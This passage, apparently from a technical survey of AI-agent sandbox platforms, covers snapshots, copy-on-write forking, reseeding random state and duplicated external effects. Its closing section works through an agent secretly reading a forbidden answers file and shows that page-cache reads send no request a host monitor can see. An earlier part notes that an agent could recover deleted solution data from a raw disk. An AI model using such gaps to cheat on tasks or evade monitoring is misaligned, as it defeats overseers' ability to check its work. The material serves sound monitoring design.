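Writing the memory takes the most time. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from E2B of about 4 seconds per GiB. At that rate, a guest with 16 GiB of memory would pause for more than a minute. The software company Cortex at first made full copies of memory and disk. Its engineers calculate in *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* that a sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk could require moving 144 GiB in and out of storage.

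### Saving only what has changed

Most of the memory saved in a snapshot is the same as in the previous one. Firecracker can have KVM record which pages of memory the guest writes to. At one bit per page, the record for a 2 GiB guest takes only 64 KiB. A "diff" snapshot contains only the pages written since the previous snapshot, and Firecracker then clears the record. If a test run changes 100 MiB, Firecracker saves 100 MiB instead of 2 GiB. Tracking the writes takes some processor time.

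A diff snapshot can't restore the guest without the snapshots before it. The operator starts with the full memory file and copies each diff over it in the order Firecracker made them. The processor and device state comes from the last snapshot alone.

Diffs also avoid unnecessary work when saving a guest that was itself restored from a snapshot. Such a guest may have loaded only part of its old memory, so a full snapshot would have to fetch the pages it never used just to write them out again. Wrenn (2026), an open-source sandbox platform, uses diffs for this reason and makes a full snapshot after ten generations to keep the chain of diffs short.

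Cortex stores disks as chunks identified by their hashes, much as Lambda does, but its chunks are 16 MiB. If an agent changes 20 chunks of a 128 GiB disk, the next snapshot adds at most 320 MiB. Cortex stores memory the same way, but in 512 KiB chunks.

AgentENV's developer, kvcache-ai, reports that the system saves memory and disk changes in under 100 ms even after heavy writing, pauses a sandbox in under 100 ms and resumes it in under 50 ms. It doesn't give the guest size for these figures. A disk that writes 2 GB a second can write only 200 MB in 100 ms, so saving more changed memory than that in the same time would require faster storage, or a snapshot that counts as complete before all of it is on disk.

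Dong and colleagues measured much longer times when they ran two other microVM platforms on their own server. In a coding workload, saves averaged 1,072 ms with E2B, which also used incremental snapshots, and 840 ms with CubeSandbox. Creating the memory snapshot took 84% of CubeSandbox's save time. The filesystem accounted for at most 11% of the time for any save or restore on either platform.

### Loading memory when the guest touches it

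When Firecracker restores a guest, it maps the memory file into its own address space instead of reading the whole file, restores the processor and device state, and lets the guest run. When the guest first touches a page, no memory backs it yet, so the processor raises a page fault and the host's kernel reads the page from the file. If the guest writes to the page, the kernel gives it a private copy, so the file stays unchanged. The host must keep the file for as long as the guest runs, and changing it would corrupt the guest's memory.

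The host's kernel can do this only with a file it can open. If the memory is in remote storage or divided into chunks, the VMM can use userfaultfd, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program handle page faults. The program registers a range of memory. The kernel sends it a message about each fault in that range, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Userfaultfd*. The guest's virtual processor waits while the program finds the data, copies it into place and signals the kernel to continue.

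These waits add up for a harness whose memory is on disk. Suppose the next test command touches 200 MiB of the saved memory (its working set). Loading these 51,200 pages one after another at 50 microseconds each would take 2.56 seconds, while one sequential read at 2 GB a second would take about 0.1 seconds. The guest would appear to resume immediately in both cases, but in the first it would spend over two seconds waiting for memory.

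*Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) introduced REAP ("record and prefetch"), a method that uses the faster read. When a function first runs from a snapshot, a monitor on the host handles its page faults and records which pages the function touches. After the function responds, the monitor copies these pages into a separate file. At every later start, it loads that file with a single read, installs the pages, and handles faults only for missing pages. Recording makes the first run slower. *Hibernate Container* applied the same idea to containers two years later, using a sample request to find the working set.

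REAP works well when each run uses much the same memory, as runs of a serverless function usually do. An agent may run tests before a snapshot and a compiler after it, and so need pages that the recording lacks. If 10% of the working set were missing from the recording, the 5,120 remaining faults would take 0.26 seconds in the example, more than twice as long as the prefetch. Memory use by the guest's kernel, the guest daemon and the harness is more predictable, so a recording should help most with those. Cortex fetches the 512 KiB around each missing page instead of using a recording. This reduces the number of fetches when neighbouring pages are needed together.

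The guest's first response after a restore can therefore take longer than the restore itself. On the server that Dong and colleagues used, E2B took 425 ms to restore a sandbox and get a response from the agent's process, and CubeSandbox took 644 ms. More than half of each time passed after the virtual machine had resumed. A restore time measured only until the virtual processors start running can therefore be less than half the delay that users experience.

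### Restoring processes without their machine

Containers have no kernel of their own to save, so a platform saves their processes. CRIU ("Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace") collects each process's memory, registers and open files from the host's kernel and later recreates the processes. gVisor can do this more directly because it implements a kernel itself and already holds the processes' state in its own data structures.

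Modal uses gVisor's save-and-restore feature to avoid repeating slow imports of Python packages. Importing the machine-learning library PyTorch takes 26,000 system calls, most of them one after another (Belotti, 2025, *Memory Snapshots*). Many go through an overlay and then the FUSE program that loads Modal's files on demand. Modal takes a snapshot after the import, then loads the saved memory instead of importing the library again. Modal's measurements show that this cuts the startup time of a program that only imports PyTorch from about 5 seconds to a median of 1.05 seconds, and that of an image-generation program from 13 seconds to 3.5.

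Modal's memory files range from 100 MiB to 10 GiB. gVisor loads the pages in the background, prioritizing those that a process is waiting for. A page that has to come over the network can still block the process for tens of milliseconds.

Restoring a snapshot that includes memory also requires a compatible processor. Belotti describes an Amazon machine that lacks an instruction that others have. If a library is already set to use that instruction when Modal saves the process, the process crashes when restored on the machine without it. Modal therefore makes separate snapshots for incompatible servers and starts the program normally if a restore fails. An agent's sandbox can't fall back on a normal start, because that would lose the agent's work.

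#### A few snapshots for many programs

A platform can't prepare a snapshot with the right packages for every program an agent might write. *Readie* describes a system that prepares a small set of gVisor snapshots, each with a different group of Python packages already in memory. The researchers model the time before a script can run as

0.32 s + 0.0031 s × size of the snapshot in MB + import time of any missing packages

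They obtained the first two numbers by restoring 50 different snapshots. One of their examples is a 32 MB snapshot with NumPy, pandas, scikit-learn and Matplotlib. Its restore time by the formula is about 0.42 seconds. A script that also needs XGBoost has to import it, which adds 0.7 seconds.

Including XGBoost would slow every restore, even for scripts that don't use it. If it took up 50 MB, it would add 0.155 seconds to each restore, so including it would save time overall only if more than about 22% of the scripts needed it. Readie chooses what to include in its snapshots with a greedy algorithm. It takes the package sets of 15,299 scripts as candidates and repeatedly adds the snapshot that most reduces the scripts' total starting time, until it runs out of storage. It fit 33 snapshots in 10 GB.

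On 1,535 other scripts, Readie's average starting time was 0.77 seconds, compared with about 4.9 seconds for one large image that contained nearly all the packages. With a separate snapshot for each package set, the average was about 2.3 seconds, because most of the snapshots had to be fetched from remote storage. On scripts from a different source, Readie's average rose to 1.86 seconds, and one in 20 took more than 7 seconds to start. When the researchers replayed agents' code from three data-analysis benchmarks, Readie cut starting time by a factor of nine, but the whole run was only 1.3 times faster.

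Compiling packages beforehand provides part of the speed advantage that snapshots have over ordinary imports. Importing pandas, PyTorch or NLTK took 2.7 to 7.3 seconds when Python had to compile the packages first and 1.0 to 2.8 seconds when they were already compiled. Restoring a snapshot took 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Readie has to leave out packages that change how others behave when imported, since a script might otherwise be affected by a package it didn't import. Its snapshots contain libraries but none of an agent's own work.

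### Going back after a single step

Some methods for solving tasks save an agent's state after almost every command. In tree search, the model tries several next steps from the same point and continues from the most promising one, so the sandbox must repeatedly return to earlier states. A harness can use `git` to undo changes to the repository, but processes in the sandbox still hold data from the abandoned attempt.

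One way to recover both the files and the running process is to restore the files, restart the agent's process and repeat its earlier actions. This took 14.2 seconds in Dong and colleagues' tests. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the process and repeating the actions took the rest. Their system, DeltaBox, avoids this work because each step changes only a small part of the sandbox, on average 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the filesystem.

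DeltaBox saves and restores files with a modified overlay filesystem. Linux normally fixes an overlay's layers when it mounts the filesystem, and changing them means closing every open file and restarting the agent's process, which took between 0.4 and 17 seconds. DeltaBox can change the layers of a mounted filesystem in 0.19 ms. To save, it seals the writable layer and adds an empty one. To restore an earlier step, it switches back to that step's layers. Each file records the version of the layer stack in which the kernel last looked it up, so if a file was open during a switch, the kernel looks it up again the next time it is used.

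For the process, DeltaBox uses `fork()`, the Linux call that duplicates a process. The copy shares its memory with the original through copy-on-write. A complete step works as follows:

1. The agent's process finishes an action and waits for the model's reply.
2. It calls `fork()`, and DeltaBox freezes the copy as a template. At the same time, DeltaBox adds the new file layer.
3. In the background, CRIU writes the changed memory to a file, in case the platform later removes the template.
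4. To return to this step, DeltaBox ends the current process, switches the file layers back and forks the template again. It sends the new process no commands until both operations are complete.

DeltaBox saves a sandbox's state in 10.83 ms, which doesn't delay the agent because it happens while the model is generating. Restoring takes 1.86 ms on average with a template and 9.29 ms with the CRIU file. In tree search on software-repair tasks, managing the sandbox's state took 1–2% of the total time with DeltaBox, compared with 39–51% for the other systems tested. DeltaBox can also save the state before a test run and restore it afterwards, which removes any caches and temporary files the tests leave behind.

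`fork()` copies only the thread that calls it, so DeltaBox can't use templates while other threads or child processes are running. In that case, it uses CRIU, which saves the whole group of processes. Connections to the model usually need their own threads, so a separate program in the guest holds those connections.

The templates also take up memory. Without limits, memory use grew to 4.7 times its original level within 28 saves. DeltaBox can skip the save after commands that only read, such as `grep` and `cat`, and run them again if the search returns to that step. Such commands accounted for 77% of the saves in one test.

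| System | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentENV | whole microVM | under 100 ms | under 50 ms | kvcache-ai, its developers |
| E2B | whole microVM | 1,072 ms | 425 ms | Dong and colleagues |
| CubeSandbox | whole microVM | 840 ms | 644 ms | Dong and colleagues |
| DeltaBox | agent's processes and task repository | 10.83 ms | 1.86 or 9.29 ms | Dong and colleagues, its developers |
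| Modal | container with PyTorch imported | not given | 1.05 s, including startup | Belotti, for the company |

DeltaBox is faster partly because it saves less. It runs inside a Firecracker guest but does not save the guest's kernel or any files outside the task's repository, so restoring an earlier state does not remove a system package that an agent installed under `/usr`. All the attempts also share one guest, so a command that crashes the guest's kernel ends them all. *Planarian* (2026) saves more of the files by putting a container's whole root filesystem on ZFS, which copies only changed blocks. It saves the processes with CRIU.

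### Saving only the disk

Many platforms save only the files and let the processes end. These disk snapshots are smaller than snapshots that include memory, and they do not depend on the processor type. According to the forum thread *How is sprite memory snapshotted and restored?*, a sandbox on Fly.io's Sprites loses its memory when it goes to sleep, so an agent that was running a test server has to start it again when the sandbox wakes.

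Before the platform seals the disk, the guest daemon can call `sync` to write out changes still in the guest's page cache. Without that call, the saved disk may be missing the last edits, as it might after a power failure. This is less of a problem for gVisor because it keeps the container's changed files itself. *Filesystem Snapshots* describes how gVisor saves these files for all the containers in a sandbox and can start the containers again before it finishes restoring the files. Only the version of gVisor that made a snapshot can restore it.

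DeepSeek uses disk snapshots to build the environments for its training tasks. Huang and colleagues have agents do this because writing tens of thousands of environments by hand would be impractical. An agent starts a sandbox, installs what the task needs, tests it and calls the `pack_diff` function, which saves the disk's changes as a new environment. DSec can start more sandboxes from that environment without a separate image build. Another internal service then checks the quality of what the agents built.

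The agent that builds a task may have seen the solution. DeepSeek therefore uses separate accounts for building and solving, and removes leftover data from the writable layer before packing it. Deleting this data may not be enough on an ext4 disk, because an agent with administrator rights could search the raw disk for it.

### Suspending sandboxes when training stops

While DeepSeek still ran its harness inside the GPU training job, each interruption of the job also ended the harness. To recover, the training program compared its saved state with a log of the sandbox's commands. It took the results of finished commands from the log instead of running them again, because repeating a command could, for example, add the same line to a file twice. Dong and colleagues list DSec as recovering only by such replay, which matches this earlier design but not the current one.

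Now that the harness runs in a sandbox, the training program has nothing to replay. But during an interruption, thousands of idle sandboxes would occupy memory until the job resumes. The training program therefore sends each of them a request to pause, and DSec handles the two main types differently:

- For a container, the edge service freezes all processes, allows the container to use swap space and has the kernel move its memory there. When it resumes the container, it first tells the kernel to start loading the memory again.
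- For a microVM, DSec saves the memory and the processor and device state, then ends the Firecracker process. Later it starts a new Firecracker process from these files.

A paused sandbox resumes automatically when it receives its next request. Products can therefore pause a sandbox while its user is away, and Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* recommends snapshots for "parking" an agent's environment between prompts.

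Huang and colleagues did not measure how long pausing and resuming take on DSec, but the time needed to save can be roughly estimated. A server saving 800 microVMs with 2 GB of memory each would write 1.6 TB, nearly half of the 3.4 TB of local storage on one of DeepSeek's test servers. At 2 GB a second, this would take more than 13 minutes. Free-page reporting and shared base images reduce the amount written, but suspending a whole server still makes little sense for an interruption of a minute or two.

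### What a snapshot cannot bring back

A snapshot can only restore what was inside the sandbox. AWS's *Working with snapshots* lists network connections as part of a Firecracker snapshot, but the snapshot holds only the guest's end of each connection. The server at the other end may have closed the connection before the restore. Firecracker does not guarantee that connections survive a restore, so programs in the guest have to detect broken ones and reconnect.

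Restoring a sandbox also doesn't undo changes the agent made to other systems. If an agent adds a record to a remote database and the platform then returns the sandbox to an earlier step, the record remains, but nothing in the sandbox shows that the agent created it, so the agent may add it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which surveys recovery methods for agents, finds that these methods cannot recover external state or reverse lasting effects. Dong and colleagues consider repeated downloads and model requests harmless. For database writes, they suggest that the remote service support transactions, that the platform hold the request until the agent can no longer return to an earlier step, or that a second action undo the first.

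Restoring a snapshot can also disrupt a guest's two clocks. The wall clock gives the date and time of day. In a restored Firecracker guest, it continues from the moment of the snapshot until a program corrects it. If it is a day behind, the guest may reject a website's new security certificate as not yet valid. The monotonic clock measures elapsed time and should normally not include the pause. Firecracker 1.16 fixed a bug that moved this clock forward by the whole pause on some hosts. The bug could have made a running test with a one-minute limit time out as soon as the guest was restored after a night in storage.

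Programs can correct for a restore if they know it happened. Firecracker 1.15 added a virtual device called VMClock that can indicate a restore, though it does not yet supply the correct time. Itazuri (2026), in *ptp*, proposed changes to Linux that give the guest a restore counter and a notification. Programs can also respond to this signal by replacing their random-number seeds, which would otherwise repeat if a platform restored one snapshot several times.

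Credentials in a snapshot may expire before anyone restores it. An access token valid for one hour will not work the next morning, and the agent may mistake the rejected request for a fault in its own code. Until the token expires, anyone who can read the snapshot's memory file can also steal and use it. Firecracker treats snapshot files as trusted, so the operator must encrypt them and check where they came from. Its only built-in check is a checksum on the processor and device state, meant to catch accidental damage. If a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credentials to each request, the snapshot doesn't contain the token, and the proxy can use a current one after every restore.

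## Forking one sandbox into many

A platform can also start several sandboxes from one snapshot at the same time. Each copy continues from the same files, processes and memory, then changes only its own state. Platforms call this forking, after the Unix call `fork()`. The original sandbox is the parent and the copies are its children.

Forking lets a search try several next steps in parallel instead of returning to the same point after each attempt. It also lets training start many rollouts from an environment that was prepared once. Dong and colleagues also describe branching partway through a training rollout. Suppose a task takes 40 steps and the difficult decision comes after step 30. Eight separate attempts take 320 steps, while one attempt that forks into eight after step 30 takes 30 + 8 × 10 = 110. This saves model calls as well as sandbox time, but any mistake in the first 30 steps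 carries over to all eight attempts.

Forking a prepared environment helps most when preparation is slow. If installing packages, compiling the project and loading a test database take 90 seconds, preparing 16 sandboxes separately takes 24 minutes of sandbox time. With forking, the platform prepares only one. On DSec, however, at least half of the microVM images are used for only one rollout, so forking would save no preparation time for them.

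If the harness runs inside the sandbox, each child also gets a copy of the conversation with the model. A harness outside the sandbox has to copy the conversation separately and connect each copy to the right child. The children then diverge because the model samples its replies at random, or because the harness gives them different instructions.

### Why copying a process is not enough

`fork()` copies a single process quickly, but an agent's work is rarely in one process. Suppose that the sandbox runs a web server with several threads and a database, and that the server calls `fork()`:

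- The copy has only the thread that made the call. If another thread held a lock at that moment, the lock stays closed in the copy and no thread is left to open it, so the copy may hang.
- Both servers use the same database process and the same files, so each sees the other's changes.
- Both also inherit the socket on which the server receives connections, so a test request may reach either of them.
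- The copy has a new process number, and programs that recorded the old number will not find it.

*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that CRIU solves much of this by recreating the whole group of processes. But CRIU first writes all their memory to disk, and each restored copy then has its own memory pages, even for data that no copy changes.

### Forking a microVM

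Forking a whole virtual machine avoids these problems because the guest's kernel, with all its processes and connections between them, is part of the copied memory. A typical fork has four steps:

1. The platform pauses the parent, takes a snapshot of its memory and disk, and lets it continue on a new, empty disk layer.
2. For each child, it starts a new VMM process that maps the saved memory file privately. The children read the same physical pages, and the host's kernel copies a page when a child first writes to it.
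3. It gives each child an empty disk layer of its own and a separate network connection.
4. It resumes the children, which should renew their identifiers and random-number state before they accept commands.

The open-source system forkd uses such private mappings and runs each child in a separate Firecracker process. Forking paused the parent for about 150 ms. In one version, the pause grew to 2.7 seconds over repeated forks of the same parent. The developers later fixed this.

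Every child starts with its parent's network address. The FOSDEM talk description *#snapsafety* gives two machines with the same network configuration as an example of what can go wrong. To avoid conflicts, the host can put each child in its own network namespace, leave the address inside unchanged and translate it to a different one outside. Open connections to remote servers remain a problem because each connection is meant to have only one client.

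E2B's *Sandbox forking* warns that a fork breaks all active connections to the parent, including terminals and command streams, so the harness has to reconnect. The pause during a fork grows with the amount of disk data changed since the last snapshot. E2B takes one snapshot per fork request, which can ask for up to 100 children. Each child starts or fails separately, so a search that asks for 16 must be able to continue with 14. According to E2B's *Fork sandbox*, the platform may also refuse a fork because the server is busy. Children live for 15 seconds unless the API request sets a longer time, and E2B's client libraries set it to five minutes.

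AgentENV forks running microVMs too. According to the trade magazine Open Source For You, it can create up to 16 children, all on the parent's server. kvcache-ai reports that AgentENV uses the host's page cache for both disk data and saved memory, so sandboxes on that server can share unchanged data. Based on the developers' reported times of 100 ms for a snapshot and 50 ms for a restore, the first child could be ready after about 150 ms, but starting 16 together may take longer.

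Forking takes longer as the number of children grows. With a program that used 64 MiB, DeepLethe's *forkd* (now documented as Sandstorm) took 126 ms to create one child, 361 ms to create 20 and 1.7 seconds to create 100. CubeSandbox took 494 ms for one and 1,064 ms for 20. Sandstorm's developers took these measurements, and a larger guest with a busy disk would probably take longer.

### How much memory the children need

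With copy-on-write, the host stores the parent's memory once and adds a page for every page that a sandbox changes:

total memory = shared base + pages changed by the parent + pages changed by each child

For a parent with 2 GiB and 16 children that each change 150 MiB, this gives

2,048 MiB + 16 × 150 MiB = 4,448 MiB ≈ 4.3 GiB

if the parent changes nothing. Seventeen separate copies would take 34 GiB.

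The calculation assumes the parent and children share the same physical pages. If the parent keeps the memory it booted with and the children map a saved file, the host may hold two copies of the base, bringing the total to about 6.3 GiB.

Children can also change more pages than expected. Writing one byte copies a whole 4 KiB page. Python stores a reference count inside most objects, so a program that only reads a list may still write to the pages that contain it. *Aquifer* (2026) examined snapshots of nine serverless functions and found that a restored microVM writes to almost every page it touches. Children of such a guest would mostly share pages that none of them uses. Programs with large read-only data, such as a loaded model or an index, should benefit more from sharing memory.

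A server can run out of memory long after a successful fork. If each of the 16 children compiles a large project and changes 1 GiB, total memory use rises from 4.3 GiB to 18 GiB. mitos (2026), an open-source system for forking Firecracker guests, reports about 3 MiB of additional memory per child, which is plausible only for a child that has done hardly any work. It counts shared pages once when deciding where to place sandboxes, limits how far the memory assigned to them can exceed the server's physical memory, and refuses new sandboxes when a server is full. According to kvcache-ai, AgentENV assigns its guests 9.6 times the memory its servers have, but ballooning and idle guests contribute to this ratio, so it does not show how much memory forking saves.

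### TimeTravelContainer's fork inside gVisor

Guo and colleagues object that microVM platforms must write the guest's memory to storage before copying it, which is slow for programs that use tens of gigabytes. Incremental snapshots reduce the amount written, and child sandboxes that map the same file share its pages, but the first full save still takes time.

TimeTravelContainer, built by researchers at NVIDIA, extends gVisor to fork a container without writing its memory to disk. It duplicates the data structures in which gVisor's kernel keeps the container's state, and marks every memory page as shared and read-only. When one of the resulting branches writes to a shared page, the write causes a page fault and the branch gets its own 4 KiB copy. Branches also share each file until one of them writes to it. If a branch stays idle, TimeTravelContainer can move only that branch's private pages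 to disk, so the branch still shares the other pages when it resumes.

This requires no administrator rights, virtualization hardware or changes to the host's kernel. However, all branches share one gVisor platform process, so they are less isolated from one another than microVMs, which each have their own VMM.

Guo and colleagues tested it with two agents for chip design. One controls Innovus, a program that places components on a chip. To copy an Innovus session, the agent normally saves a checkpoint, starts the program again and loads the checkpoint. This took 86.5 seconds for a small design and 185.7 seconds for a larger one, while forking took 1.03 and 3.01 seconds. The larger design used 1.8 times as much memory and took almost three times as long to fork, although they call the fork time largely independent of memory size.

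The saving in memory shrank as the copies did their own work, which here meant checking the design and editing it three times:

| Design and number of copies | When measured | Separate copies | Forked copies | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 6 | after forking | 25.1 GB | 7.5 GB | 70% |
| Smaller, 6 | after the work | 27.9 GB | 12.2 GB | 56% |
| Larger, 6 | after forking | 50.1 GB | 14.0 GB | 72% |
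| Larger, 6 | after the work | 62.4 GB | 40.9 GB | 34% |
| Larger, 2 | after the work | 20.5 GB | 15.5 GB | 24% |

The other agent repairs errors in chip layouts and starts the program KLayout afresh to check each round of repairs. For the largest design, one such call took 8,527 seconds. With a prepared KLayout process to fork from, it took 49.3 seconds, but someone first has to prepare that process. Ten calls should therefore take about

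8,527 s + 10 × 49.3 s = 9,020 s

The researchers measured 9,032 seconds for ten calls with forking and 85,273 without. That is a speedup of 9.4, compared with 173 for a single call, and it would keep growing with more calls. For small designs, which KLayout loads quickly, the speedup was only 1.7 to 2.1.

Guo and colleagues replayed fixed sequences of tool operations, so the measured times exclude the time the model takes to run. They compared forking only with the tools' own ways of saving or restarting, so their results do not show whether TimeTravelContainer is faster than a microVM fork. Most coding tools start in seconds, so a coding agent would probably gain about as much as the small designs did, unless its sandbox contains a large database or a long build.

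### Forking across servers

Servers cannot share pages of ordinary memory, so each needs its own copy of the base. The sixteen children in the example above need 4.3 GiB on one server, but about 10.3 GiB if they are split evenly across four.

The base also has to travel over the network. Sending 2 GiB at 10 Gbit/s takes about 1.7 seconds. If the parent's server sent the base to 15 others over one such connection, the last would have it after about 26 seconds. The newest disk data may also exist only on the parent's server. Every target server needs a compatible processor.

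TimeTravelContainer starts a remote child with empty memory and fetches 1 MiB chunks as the child accesses them, either from the parent's server or from shared storage. The child starts sooner, but its first commands have to wait for chunks to arrive. If the chunks come from the parent's server and that server fails, the child loses all memory it has not yet fetched. Guo and colleagues give no timings for remote forks. In mitos, a server uses hashes to identify the chunks it lacks and fetches only those, but the developers had tested the system on only one server.

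Many agent sandboxes fit on one server because they are usually idle at different times. Keeping all the children of one parent on the same server loses some of this benefit, because sixteen children wait for the model together and may then all start the same test run within seconds of one another.

### Shared randomness and identity

Computers generate most random numbers by calculation. The kernel collects unpredictable data, such as the timing of hardware events, and uses it as a seed to compute a sequence of numbers. Many programs take a seed from the kernel and then compute their own sequence. A fork copies the state of all these generators, so the child sandboxes can produce the same random numbers.

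Amazon met this problem before there were agent platforms, because Lambda's SnapStart, which Brooker (2022) describes, starts many copies of a function from one snapshot. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, explain what can go wrong:

- Two children may store different records under the same supposedly unique identifier. Services also use identifiers to recognize repeated requests, so if two children send different requests with the same one, the service may ignore the second.
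- Programs often wait for a random time before they retry a failed request, so that they do not all retry at once. Children with the same random numbers do retry at once.
- Encryption can fail completely. Common methods compute a stream of bits *k* from a secret key and a nonce, a number that a program must use only once with that key, and combine the stream with the message.

In the last case, two children that encrypt messages *p*₁ and *p*₂ with the same key and nonce produce *c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Anyone who intercepts both can compute

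*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

without the key, and can often work out both messages from the result. For one widely used method, NIST allows a chance of such a repeat of at most one in 2³², or about four billion. After a fork, a repeat can be almost certain.

Children also inherit the same memory layout. Operating systems place programs at random addresses to make memory errors harder to exploit, but if an attacker learns an address in one child, it is also valid in the processes that the other children inherited.

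Some identifiers are easy to overlook. Firecracker's *Entropy for Clones* mentions `boot_id`, a random value that Linux sets once at startup, and a file where the system may save a random seed for its next startup. It recommends deleting this file before taking a snapshot.

Access tokens are riskier because every child can use the parent's tokens. A remote service cannot tell the children apart, and revoking a token to stop one child stops them all. mitos therefore does not fork a sandbox that holds secrets unless the caller explicitly permits it. Keeping tokens in a proxy outside the sandbox also solves this, as long as the proxy can identify each child.

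#### How the guest's kernel detects a fork

The virtual machine generation identifier (VMGenID) lets a guest detect that it is a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* defines it as 128 random bits that the VMM places in memory the guest can read:

1. Before a child resumes, the VMM writes a new random value there.
2. It sends the guest a notification.
3. The guest's kernel reads the value and sees that it has changed.
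4. The kernel mixes the value into its random-number generator, so that each child continues with a different sequence.

The identifier stays the same when a guest only pauses, reboots or moves to another host while running, because none of these creates a second copy. Linux has supported the identifier since version 5.18, and Firecracker later added the device that provides it to guests.

*#SNAPSAFETY*, a 2024 FOSDEM slide deck from Amazon, calls the mechanism "slightly racy" because the guest resumes before it has handled the notification. Until it does, a program may request a random number and get one from the old sequence.

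#### What programs must do themselves

Reseeding the kernel's random number generator does not reseed the generators inside programs that were already running. A Python process started after the fork gets a new seed from the kernel, but a notebook or test server started earlier keeps its old generator state, so Python's `random` module gives the same numbers in every child. Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, identifies this as the problem that VMGenID left unsolved.

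Linux at first did not notify programs of a new identifier. It also hides the identifier's value from them because it uses the value as a source of randomness. Later versions send programs an event, and the VMClock restore counter, from patches by Chalios, gives them another way to find out. Programs still have to watch for these signals and respond.

Brooker and colleagues compared VMGenID with two interfaces that they had proposed for Linux:

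| | MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND | VMGenID | SysGenID |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | the kernel erases marked memory before the snapshot | a random identifier | a counter |
| Can keep secrets out of the snapshot | yes | no | no |
| Platform can wait until programs have responded | no | no | yes |
| Also works for a process fork | yes, with a related setting | no | no |

With the first interface, a program marks the memory that holds its random number generator's state. If it later finds only zeros there, it takes a new seed. Getting that seed from the kernel took 11 microseconds. Checking the marked memory each time caused a 13-fold slowdown in a generator that only counts upwards, but had no measurable effect on a real one from the encryption library OpenSSL.

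None of the three can fully prevent repeats. If the platform forks a sandbox after a program creates a nonce but before the program uses it, every child will use the same nonce, even though the generator worked correctly. To prevent this, the program would have to create, use and discard the nonce without a fork in between, which operating systems do not generally guarantee. Brooker and colleagues conclude that something outside the program must hold back connections and other effects until reseeding is complete. Lambda can do this because a function acts only while it handles a request. Even on Lambda, a program must not keep random values from one request to the next.

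An agent's sandbox is harder to control because a server that the agent started may keep working in the background, even if the platform forks the sandbox while the agent waits for the model. The platform could block each child's network access until the guest daemon confirms that the kernel has reseeded its random number generator, but this would not remove a nonce that a program had already stored.

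AWS tells customers who build microVM images to create unique values only after a microVM starts, to use a startup function to reset any created earlier, and to use AWS's version of OpenSSL adapted for snapshots. A developer who knows the application can do this, but an agent may have installed and started almost anything before a mid-task fork, and the platform has no list of generators to reset. Restarting the affected programs is the safest remedy, but it loses the in-memory state that the fork was meant to preserve.

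### One request sent sixteen times

The children all start with the same conversation, so the model may well generate the same next step for each of them, even if they have separate identities. If that step is an email to a customer, 16 children will send 16 emails, and deleting 15 of the children afterward does not recall any of the emails.

Nakajima (2026), in *Replay Is a Family of Assertions*, divides external effects into four kinds, which need different treatment after a fork:

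- An action with no lasting effect, such as reading a web page, is safe for every child.
- Setting a record to a fixed value gives the same result however often the children repeat it.
- Creating a cloud server is reversible, as long as someone remembers to delete it.
- An email or a published message is final.

Nakajima also checked 317,296 possible fork points in 5,540 public agent logs. At 11% of them, the log contained a request to a model but not yet its result, so a child could not safely continue. At another 38%, a child could continue only if the platform supplied the recorded result instead of sending the request again. The logs contained 121 actual forks, but none crossed an external effect, so they do not test the hardest cases.

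An effect that can be reversed still lasts until someone reverses it. *Safe to Resume?* gives the example of an agent that creates a new cloud credential and fails before recording it. If 16 children each create a credential and the search keeps only one child, 15 working credentials may remain that no agent has a record of.

Remote services often detect repeated requests by their identifiers, but this does not work reliably with agents. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this method with Claude Code and a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfers with the same identifier. They restored the agent to a point just before a transfer it had already made. In all ten trials, the agent generated a new identifier and the bank paid twice. In ten trials without restoring the agent, there were no duplicates. The children of a fork have the same problem, except that they run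 in parallel. If they share an identifier, a service may drop different requests as repeats, and if each creates its own, the service accepts every duplicate.

Zheng and colleagues propose a proxy that keeps a record of every irreversible tool call, stored outside the agent's state. When a restored agent sends the same payment again, the proxy returns the recorded answer without paying again. A second language model judges whether two requests mean the same thing. If they differ, the proxy blocks the new one until someone explicitly declares a new branch. The researchers have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request or be deceived by a manipulated one. For planned forks, the proxy would also need one record for all the children and would have to handle their requests one at a time, because 16 identical payments may arrive before the bank has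 answered the first.

Operators can avoid most of these problems by deciding before the fork what the children may reach. A test database inside the sandbox forks with everything else, so each child can change its own copy. The platform can block the children's access to services it cannot copy during the search, then restore access only for the selected child.

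## What the host can see of the agent's file operations

A platform can block an agent's network requests because they have to pass through the host, but many file operations never leave the sandbox because the guest's kernel can handle them in its own memory. The host receives only the work that kernel can't do alone, and the amount depends on the type of storage and on what the guest has already cached.

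Suppose that a coding agent runs a short script with six steps:

1. It opens `private/answers.json`, a 6 KB file with the solution to its task.
2. It reads the whole file.
3. It reads the file again without closing it in between.
4. It changes `config.py` with three small writes and closes it.
5. It renames `config.py` to `settings.py`.
6. It saves a copy of the answers in `/dev/shm`, a directory that Linux keeps in memory, and deletes the copy.

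The task's rules forbid the agent to read the answers, but the guest's file permissions allow it. Every step of the script makes system calls to the guest's kernel, which can identify the process that made them, so a monitor in that kernel could record the whole script. The host has much less information about these steps.

### Virtual disks

A request to a virtio-blk disk starts with a 16-byte header. *virtio blk*, the Linux source file that defines it, lists three fields: the type of request (such as read, write or flush), a priority, and the number of the first 512-byte sector. Buffers for the data and a status byte follow the header. Nothing in the request identifies a file, a process or a user.

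To open `answers.json`, the guest's kernel requests any directory and inode blocks that it doesn't already have in memory. If the file's data start at block 81,250, the host receives a request in step 2 to read 8 KiB from sector 650,000. Step 3 sends no request, because the data are now in the guest's page cache. If another program in the guest had read the file earlier, step 2 would send none either, and the agent could read the answers without any request to the host.

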